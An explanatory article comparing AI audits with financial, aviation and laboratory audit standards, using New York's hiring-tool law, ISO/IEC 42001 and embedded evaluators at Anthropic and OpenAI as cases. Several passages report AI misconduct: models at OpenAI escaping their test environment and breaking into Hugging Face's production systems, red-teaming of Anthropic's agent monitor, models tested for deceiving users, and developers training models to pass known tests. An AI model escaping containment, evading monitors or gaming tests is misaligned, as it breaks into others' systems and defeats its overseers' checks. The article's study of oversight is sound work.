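# How AI audits fall short of traditional audit standards: independence, traceability and repeatability

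## What an audit is expected to be, and what is called an AI audit

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that other people can rely on. For example, an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules, and an inspector compares a food factory's records with a hygiene standard. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, or a claim that the audited organisation (the auditee) has made about itself. Investors and shoppers mostly cannot inspect the books or the factory themselves, so they depend on the auditor to do it properly.

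In the last ten years or so, researchers, companies and legislators have applied the word "audit" to artificial intelligence, and its meaning has broadened. "AI audit" can now refer to a consultancy calculating how often a hiring program selects women, a certification body reading a software firm's risk policies, or a nonprofit spending a few weeks attacking a company's internal safeguards. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 on AI audits that look at how the parts of a system work together. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed a new way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and together they proposed more than 28 different approaches. These documents cover a narrow part of the literature, and the searches date from November 2024. But Davis and colleagues see the term used loosely in AI auditing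 generally, often for work that lacks independent oversight, a basic condition of audits in older fields.

### Audit, evaluation and assessment

An evaluation is any measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do. If a model answers 70 of 100 virology questions correctly, that score is an evaluation result. It can serve as audit evidence once someone has stated the claim it helps to check. For example, if a company has promised to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60, an auditor can use the score, along with evidence about the safeguards, to judge whether the company kept its promise.

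*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It uses "assessment" as an umbrella term that includes evaluation and verification, and it defines verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used to train a model. The paper defines an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance about them.

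Some people mistook METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, for an auditor. METR replied in a short post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless count one METR review among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of four assurance levels that they propose. (Three METR staff members are among the paper's many co-authors, though co-authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.) METR was reviewing a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Calling this review an audit is at least defensible, because METR drew on unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, which is much closer to an auditor's work than running a benchmark.

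Auditors also sort their work by who does it for whom. The usual reference is ISO 19011, from the International Organization for Standardization, now in its fourth edition as ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, cites its definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process, and distinguishes three types:

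- In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation examines itself, usually through a team with no responsibility for the activity under review.
- In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a maker of medical devices checks the firm that sells it components.
- In a third-party audit, the auditor comes from outside both the auditee and its business partners.

ISO 19011 is mainly for internal and supplier audits. For third-party certification, ISO (2025) pointed readers of the draft edition to a separate, more demanding standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

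Internal audits of AI have a credibility problem. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes it partly to organisations running the audits in different ways and partly to the results rarely being shared outside the organisation. Internal audits are still useful because an internal team can catch a flaw before the product is released, whereas an outside auditor who arrives after release may find it only once it has done harm.

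### Independence, traceability and repeatability

Independence is freedom from interests and pressures that could bias the auditor's judgement. Financial auditors must be independent both in fact and in the eyes of outsiders. In the United States, an accountant may not audit a listed company while owning its shares, or audit books that the accountant's own firm kept. Appearance matters separately because outsiders cannot directly observe an auditor's motives. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's partners may have believed that the consulting money did not influence them, but few others believed it after Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

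Traceability is the ability to follow a conclusion back to its evidence, test and criterion, and forward again. Aviation software has an unusually strict version. Under DO-178C, the guidance that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, developers of critical software keep links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it, the tests for it and the recorded results. For example, a requirement might be that the software warn the crew when cabin pressure falls below a set value. Working forward from it, a reviewer finds the detailed requirements derived from it, the code, the tests that simulate falling pressure and the logged results. If a link is missing, nobody has shown that the warning works. Working back from the code, the reviewer may find a function that no requirement explains, which someone must then justify or remove.

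Davis and colleagues list traceable procedures among the conditions of aerospace audits, along with independent external auditors and tests at the level where a fault would occur (a fault of the whole system needs a test of the whole system). They judge that AI systems largely lack these protections. Even in aviation, complete records are of little help if the manufacturer's own staff review them in a hurry. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues point to control software that Boeing updated and deployed without adequate review, while Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification.

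The remaining expectation comes from laboratory measurement and has two halves. Repeatability means that the same team gets a consistent result when it runs the same test again under the same conditions. Reproducibility means that a different team gets a consistent result from the documented method. Laboratories put numbers on both. In the scheme of the standard ISO 5725,

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

where s_r is the spread (standard deviation) of repeated results within one laboratory, s_L is the spread between laboratories, and s_R is the total spread to expect when different laboratories measure the same thing.

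Suppose several laboratories measure lead in the same drinking water, with s_r at 0.2 micrograms per litre and s_L at 0.5. Then s_R is the square root of 0.04 + 0.25, or about 0.54. In 95 percent of cases, two results from one laboratory will differ by less than about 2.8 × 0.2, or roughly 0.6, and two results from different laboratories by less than about 2.8 × 0.54, or roughly 1.5. If the legal limit is 10, one laboratory could report 10.4 and a second, equally competent, could report 9.5. Whether the water passes would then depend on which laboratory tested it, and a laboratory that only repeated its own test would not discover this. The same could happen to the imaginary company with its safeguards threshold of 60 if one team scored its model at 62 and another at 57.

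Neither property makes a result true. Every laboratory may have calibrated its instruments on the same faulty sample.

### How much an audit promises

An audit conclusion carries a level of assurance, which is how much confidence the auditor intends it to give, and accountants mainly use two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. The auditor confirms balances with the bank, watches staff count the stock and tests samples of invoices. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, mostly asking questions and checking whether the figures look plausible together, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. A listed company's annual accounts normally get reasonable assurance,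 while its quarterly or half-year figures often get limited assurance or none.

Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not certainty. Auditors test samples and use judgement, and managers who collude can forge documents that look genuine. The accounting firm EY had approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" between a public that takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud and auditors who see their task as more modest. Poor auditing also contributes to this gap. Germany's audit regulator fined EY over the Wirecard audits, so the limits of auditing only partly explain that failure. But even a sound audit by an independent firm with perfect records can miss an error or a determined lie,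 and there is no reason to expect better of an AI audit.

### What people now call AI audits

New York City has enforced a requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An employer that screens candidates with such a tool must have had an independent auditor examine it within the previous year. The auditor, often a consultancy or a small specialist firm, uses data on past candidates to calculate the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selected. Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate gives an "impact ratio". If the tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The employer then posts a summary of the ratios on its website. A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment practice treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no ratio that a tool has to reach.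 Without a pass mark, this looks more like an evaluation that follows a fixed procedure than an audit.

**Certification of an AI management system.** The auditor examines the company and hardly looks at the model. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines by which an organisation controls some part of its work, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI. A certification body first reads the company's documents. Its auditors then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow them. They check whether anybody assessed the risks of each AI system, who approves changes, and what happens after an incident. The company gets a certificate that names the part of the business it covers and is normally valid for three years, with yearly checks in between. This is the most conventional of the four kinds, since it borrows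 its procedures from decades of certifying quality and information security. A customer learns little from it about how any model behaves, because a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still release a model that gives dangerous advice.

**Outside testing before release** examines the model and mostly not the company. The testers include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and private organisations such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), they have typically worked through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, without seeing the developer's live internal systems. They test what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and increasingly what it is inclined to do, such as deceive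 its user.

The results appear sometimes in a separate report and sometimes in the system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, system cards often left out details of method and at times did not name the evaluator. Even so, testing by the two government bodies found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

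Its weak point is timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing the final version shortly before public release comes too late or examines the wrong thing. A company may already have been using the model internally for a long time, and many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the events of 2026 support the argument. The most serious incident of the summer, described below, involved models still in internal testing.

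**Review by embedded evaluators.** An embedded evaluator is an outsider to whom an AI company gives temporary access to its internal systems and staff, usually on its premises and on terms close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues date the first case to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

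The next case was an investigation of models inside OpenAI that had escaped their test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to establish what the models had done. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

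Larger arrangements followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

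Embedded reviews can end in published disagreement, which is a good sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is close to a full audit, since METR judged Anthropic's claim against a criterion that Anthropic had stated. However, readers can check little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

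There are also few rules. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, proposes some, including that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Most people who do this work call themselves evaluators, which for now seems more accurate than "auditors".

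### Why the wording matters in December 2026

Until recently, an AI company that invited outsiders to examine its work could call the result whatever it liked, but that is changing. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators to test models. Auditing compliance and testing models are different tasks.

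The same ambiguity appears in the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with the White House in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic says it pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators", but the deadlines that the White House published in December mention only an auditor, whom each company is to hire by the end of that month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' own minimum standards for technical safety controls are due on 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

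## Deciding what the audit tests against, and how much of the system it covers

An auditor who starts work under the White House accord in early January, before the companies' own standards are due, will have to decide what to judge the company against and which parts of it to examine. AI auditors face these questions in nearly every engagement. Accountants seldom do, because accounting rules and company law largely answer them in advance. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, looked for methods that public bodies auditing government spending could use. They found no unified global approach to auditing AI and no standard requirements for auditing it in the public sector.

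### What makes criteria usable

Accountants also give assurance on matters other than past financial figures, such as a company's carbon emissions. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for that work, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) applies the same characteristics to AI audits.

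Suppose a company claims that its chatbot is safe for teenagers. An auditor cannot test this claim until somebody restates it as something observable, such as "In 1,000 test conversations in which a simulated 15-year-old hints at self-harm, the chatbot never describes a method and suggests a helpline at least 950 times." The auditor can then use the list from ISAE 3000 to look for faults in this criterion.

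- Relevant criteria bear on a decision that readers have to make. Parents who are deciding whether to allow the chatbot care about self-harm, so the attempt does well here.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change the decision. The attempt ignores eating disorders, drugs and sexual content, so it supports a claim about self-harm and not the claim that the company made.
- Reliable criteria lead different auditors to similar conclusions from similar evidence. Most people would agree on whether a reply contains a helpline number.
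- Neutral criteria do not favour a particular result. If the company knows that its safeguards weaken in long conversations and proposes to test only short ones, the criterion is biased.
- Understandable criteria mean the same to the reader as to the auditor. Parents may not realise that software played the 15-year-old.

These characteristics can conflict. Auditors can reliably count how often a chatbot gives a helpline number, but the chatbot can give the number and then say something cruel. The criterion "responds with care" is closer to what parents want to know, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether a response meets it.

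Without criteria, the auditor has only an evaluation, such as a count of 930 helpline suggestions in 1,000 conversations. The pass mark also has to be set before the score is known, since a company that knows its score is 930 can choose a pass mark of 925. Lam and colleagues therefore want criteria that anyone can read. They also want an auditor to be able to form an unambiguous opinion on each criterion from evidence the auditor can get.

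### Many methods and few shared standards

Research on AI auditing has not yet produced such criteria, or at least none that researchers share. The best evidence is the review by Davis and colleagues, who searched six academic databases, added 77 documents from their own collection, and had pairs of reviewers vote on which documents to keep. The 58 they kept contain so many different approaches, including scorecards, simulations, plug-ins and mobile apps, that few teams can have been working on the same one.

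The 58 documents listed 33 different qualities to assess, with an average of seven per document and 18 in one case. Technical performance was the most common (69 percent of documents), followed by transparency (57 percent). Some of the labels overlap. One document used "trust" as a heading for fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security, so a good result on "trust" there would be hard to compare with a good result on "transparency" elsewhere. At most two documents (fewer than 5 percent) referred to an established standard or certification. Only about a third produced a pass, a fail or some other definite category as their result.

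The auditor is also hard to identify. Over half of the documents never use the word "auditor". Nearly two thirds describe several roles sharing the work, and the system's developers take part in almost half. Davis and colleagues conclude that in these arrangements the auditor effectively becomes the auditee, and that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

These figures describe researchers better than working auditors. About four fifths of the 58 documents are journal articles or conference papers, and audit firms rarely publish their methods. A researcher proposing something new has less reason to cite an existing standard than a firm that sells certificates. Davis and colleagues also left out standards published by ISO and the engineering body IEEE, so their review does not measure how much auditing follows those standards. They kept only audits of how a system's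 parts work together, which would normally exclude a bias audit of a single model. Their searches ended two years ago, before the first embedded evaluators. The finding that researchers had not settled on criteria by late 2024 is solid, but the percentages would probably differ in a sample of commercial audits.

### A law that fixes the calculation

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, names one measure to compute, the impact ratio, which avoids the problem of 33 qualities. The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and must state how many people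 the calculation excluded because their sex or race was unknown.

Auditors have applied this criterion inconsistently, although it requires only division. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. A group's rate divided by the highest rate cannot exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

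The choice of data makes a bigger difference. The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose that employers A and B both use it, with these results:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 9 of 100 (9%) | 0.90 |
| A and B pooled | 60 of 300 (20%) | 37 of 200 (18.5%) | 0.925 |

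The pooled ratio is better than the ratio at either employer. Half of the women applied to A, which selects many people, but only a third of the men did, and this lifts the women's overall rate. If the men had also split evenly between the two employers, their pooled rate would have been 25 percent and the ratio 0.185 / 0.25, or 0.74. Most of the improvement therefore comes from where people applied, not from how the tool treated them.

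An auditor who uses only A's records will report 0.70 for A, below the usual warning threshold of 0.8, while one who pools them with B's will report 0.925. Both have followed the law and calculated correctly, and their results can differ this way without any pressure from A.

A third auditor might ask whether the gap at A could be chance. The usual test divides the gap between the two rates by the spread that chance alone would produce:

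z = (0.40 − 0.28) / √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.8

Here 0.34 is A's overall selection rate. Statisticians commonly want z to be at least 1.96 before they rule out chance, so this auditor could report that A's data do not establish a difference between men and women. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be about 5.7, well above that threshold. The law does not require this test.

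People reading A's website may not be able to tell which calculation it shows. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit, and several employers had posted reports that seemed to contain the same underlying results.

Employers use scoring tools in ways that the median rule does not capture. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate while the published figure is still 1.

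When an employer has too little past data, the auditor may use test data instead, and 16 percent of the reports did. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, so such an audit was very unlikely to find a disparity, even if the real tool produces one.

Missing data are much more common. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could move the results. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x). For example, suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 20 applicants are of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate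 is 36 / 120 and the ratio falls to 0.75. If the tool selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.17. Across the audits that disclosed enough for this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure dropped to 28 percent, which still leaves many ratios that an employer could not be sure were at least 0.8.

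Even in the published figures, 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so a ratio that low has no consequences under it.

### Who complies, and who checks

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. The other 98 percent did not necessarily break the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. In an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, Wright and colleagues called the result "null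 compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city department that enforces the law. The Comptroller judged its enforcement over the two years to June 2025 "ineffective". The department waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received two. That number is weak evidence that employers complied, because when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department.

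The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. According to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Some of the 17 may not be breaches, but such different counts from the same documents under the same law suggest that the criterion is less clear than it looks.

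The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions at the department. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so more employers will probably publish audits. But enforcement will not settle whether A's ratio is 0.70 or 0.925, because the law permits both.

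### Where better criteria might come from

Lam and colleagues want hiring audits to work more like financial ones. They wrote 14 criteria for Local Law 144, eight of them about the calculation. The company has to define the tool, describe the data and justify its choices, such as whether "selected" means getting an interview or getting the job. An auditor of employer A would then have to judge the decision to pool the data instead of taking it as given. The criteria also include a test of statistical significance. The other six cover whether somebody at the company is accountable for bias and actually does the work, and whether the company has assessed the tool's risks. The company submits documents, and the auditor forms a first opinion and then verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff rerun the calculation. The auditor publishes a verdict on each criterion and an overall verdict.

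Much of this goes beyond the law, and an employer can hire a cheaper auditor who only computes the ratios. Lam and colleagues admit that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients. The admission is more persuasive because they all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits and produced 16 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. A pass mark alone would not solve this problem. One auditor in the New York sample declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published failure from that auditor. The auditor may be lenient, or employers may drop tools that fail and then have nothing to publish.

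Under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, a company writes a "statement of applicability", in which it goes through the standard's 38 reference controls and explains why it left any out. The certification auditor then checks whether those choices are justified. International committees wrote the standard, so it is more neutral than anything a company writes for itself, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. But the company largely decides its own objectives and how much risk it will accept. So Employer A, or the firm that sold it the tool, could hold a valid certificate even with a ratio of 0.70.

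A newer scheme adds tests of the product to a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. Many software buyers in the United States already demand these examinations. The scheme also uses AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures such agents. Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute, AICPA, now offer the two together, with technical tests of the agents that the assessor repeats every quarter. Desai, whose own firm sells AI assurance, calls the combined scheme promising.

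The quarterly tests improve on ISO/IEC 42001 because somebody regularly looks at what the agent does. An insurer has reason to want criteria that predict losses, but it also has reason to want customers. Writing about AI assessments in general, Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. A badge that combines two certificates seems especially open to this misreading.

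None of these schemes goes into much detail about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. The most specific criteria for those risks are in the safety frameworks that frontier AI companies publish, where they typically promise certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against its own policies, alongside regulations and industry best practice. Auditors can start doing this immediately, and the company cannot complain that the criteria are unreasonable, because it wrote them. METR could disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold only because Anthropic had published one.

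Such criteria do badly on neutrality, for the same reason. Auditing a company against its own promises rewards vagueness, because vague promises are easier to meet than exact ones. The criteria also do badly on completeness, because an auditor who only follows the framework will not look at a risk that the company forgot or preferred not to mention. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by adding outside standards and by letting auditors define their own metrics instead of validating those the company has picked. For a frontier company, this seems the best starting point available in December 2026, provided the auditor may also report that the framework itself is inadequate.

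Lam and colleagues want the criteria public, while Brundage and colleagues want to protect them against gaming, since a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it. Schools handle this problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. An auditor could likewise publish the requirement that a chatbot never describe a method of self-harm, and withhold the 1,000 test conversations.

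### Testing a model does not test the system

An audit with good criteria can still miss a failure if it covers too little of the system. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and control software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The software was doing what its designers had specified, so it could have passed a test against its specification. The failure came from the combination of a single sensor, software that relied on it, and crews who had no training for the situation. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it.

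Davis and colleagues use the crashes to argue for auditing whole AI systems. The crashes also show the limits of such audits, because they happened even though the aerospace industry had been auditing how components fit together since the 1960s. An auditor who looks at the whole system can come across a wrong assumption about how people will behave, which an auditor of a single component would not, but can still accept it.

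Most measurement in AI covers components rather than whole systems. Davis and colleagues cite a study by Rismani and colleagues in which 57 percent of responsible AI measures applied to the model and 3 percent to the full system. They also found researchers who said they were auditing systems for recognising skin cancer but reported only figures for the model, such as the share of cancers it detected.

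A hospital might use a model to flag urgent patients. The model may do very well on a benchmark and then fail because the hospital's database sends it dates in the wrong format. Doctors may ignore its warnings on a busy night, or trust it so much that they stop checking for themselves. The model may also rely on summaries written by a commercial language model, which the supplier may update without telling the hospital. Davis and colleagues found that problems between two AI systems were the hardest to audit. Auditors tended to assess the supplier's model and the customer's use of it separately, and the two organisations rarely worked together.

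The same gap appears in hiring. Lam and colleagues describe a tool that displays candidates in pages, and recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. Small differences in score then decide who gets an interview. An auditor who examines only the scores will miss this, but might notice it by watching a recruiter use the tool.

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a system as the whole. A model may give dangerous answers when tested on its own, even though filters in the finished product block nearly all of them. Or it may look harmless until the company connects it to web search and a program that runs code. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the digital systems, the computing hardware and the way the company makes decisions.

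Some risks lie outside the model. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed how heavily Belo depended on one supplier.

A wider scope is harder to audit, though. More organisations have to give the auditor access, and many refuse. The criteria also get vaguer. Anyone can calculate a model's error rate, but there is no comparable figure for whether doctors keep enough authority over its advice, and only about 7 percent of the documents in Davis and colleagues' review assessed this kind of oversight. Often the auditor will have to cover only part of the system and state plainly which part. Wilson and colleagues did this in an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, which they limited to one product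 because they could not get access to more. A clearly limited audit is more useful to readers than a claim about the whole system based only on tests of the model.

### The case against fixing standards early

Auditors badly need shared criteria, but the objection to writing them now is that the methods are immature, and a bad test can last for decades once it is official. For example, American agencies adopted the warning line of 0.8 in hiring in 1978. The federal agency for equal employment still describes it as "merely a rule of thumb", yet Gerchick and colleagues found that it has shaped how people audit hiring algorithms. New York's median rule could last as long. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits of frontier AI could turn into a checkbox exercise or fall behind the technology, and Lam and colleagues add that companies may capture the process of writing standards.

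Waiting to set a standard also has drawbacks. New York's auditors could not agree on which group to divide by even though they had a formula, and the variation would have been greater without one. Clients can also shop for a lenient auditor more easily when nobody has defined a proper audit.

A written standard can also be revised. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending, wrote its own framework for auditing algorithms and has applied it to systems that the government uses. By 2024 the framework had reached version 2.0. Because the framework is public, Brand and colleagues could criticise that version for lumping data and models together and for not dealing with human rights in general, and the court can act on their criticisms.

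The objection is strongest against putting a particular metric or threshold into a statute, which legislators may not revisit for years. It is weak against requirements that make sense for any test: that the auditor names the version of the system and the parts left out, describes the data, sets any pass mark before testing and reports an outcome for each criterion. When Lam and colleagues surveyed the regulations, only the European Union's rules for auditing large online platforms defined the possible outcomes, as "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". The test methods could go in an annex with an expiry date. Rules like these would have required employer A to disclose on its website that its 0.925 included another company's applicants, without first requiring agreement on the best way to measure bias.

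## Choosing and paying an auditor who does not depend on the company

Each company that signed the White House accord will presumably pick its own auditor, agree on the fee and decide whether to rehire the firm. Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors work under rules, built up over decades, that limit how far a client's money and goodwill can influence the result. AI evaluators have only started to write such rules, and most of those are voluntary.

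### Five threats and the rules against them

The international code of ethics for accountants groups the ways an auditor can lose independence under five "threats". The code and national laws contain rules against each of them, for example:

| Threat | How it can arise | A typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor owns shares in the client or cannot afford to lose its fees | No shares in the client, no fee that depends on the result, a limit on income from one client |
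| Self-review | The auditor checks figures that a colleague prepared | No bookkeeping or valuations for an audit client |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's shares or argues its case in court | No such work for an audit client |
| Familiarity | The auditor has worked with the same finance director for 15 years | Rotation: in the United States, the lead partner leaves after five years and stays away for five |
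| Intimidation | The finance director threatens to replace an auditor who objects | Independent directors hire and dismiss the auditor |

Audit rules limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client. Under the international code, a firm that gets more than 15 percent of its income from one listed client for two years running must have an outside accountant review the audit. After five such years it normally has to give up the client. British rules are stricter, with limits of 10 percent for a listed client and 15 percent for any other. A firm can afford to refuse to sign a client's accounts if it would lose 2 percent of its income, but it might have to dismiss staff if it would lose 40 percent.

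Cooling-off periods apply when auditors take jobs with their clients. In the United States, if a member of an audit team becomes the client's finance chief within about a year of working on the audit, the audit firm can no longer audit that client. Without this rule, an auditor could use the audit to try to impress a future employer.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Several things threatened Arthur Andersen's independence from Enron. The best known is the $27 million it earned from consulting and other work in 2000, on top of its $25 million audit fee. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit work, so its auditors were partly reviewing their own colleagues' work. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen, and Andersen's team had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's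 accounting, Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

A limit of 10 or 15 percent on the share of an audit firm's revenue that comes from one client would not have helped. Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. But David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron audit, earned more than $1 million for his work, and his career depended largely on this one client. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron, considered that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

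Enron went bankrupt that December. Duncan had ordered staff to shred documents, and in August 2002 Andersen gave up its audit licences. The firm lost far more than Enron ever paid it. Andersen's reputation was worth too much to risk for one client, as economists sometimes argue is true of auditors in general, but the people deciding about Enron also had their own pay and promotion to consider.

### Who pays the evaluators

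Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the clearest current case of an AI company paying its evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government money would be better but that neither was available yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and makes money helping other businesses adopt AI. If its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, their colleagues could find Claude harder to sell. American rules generally forbid accounting firms from being in business with companies they audit.

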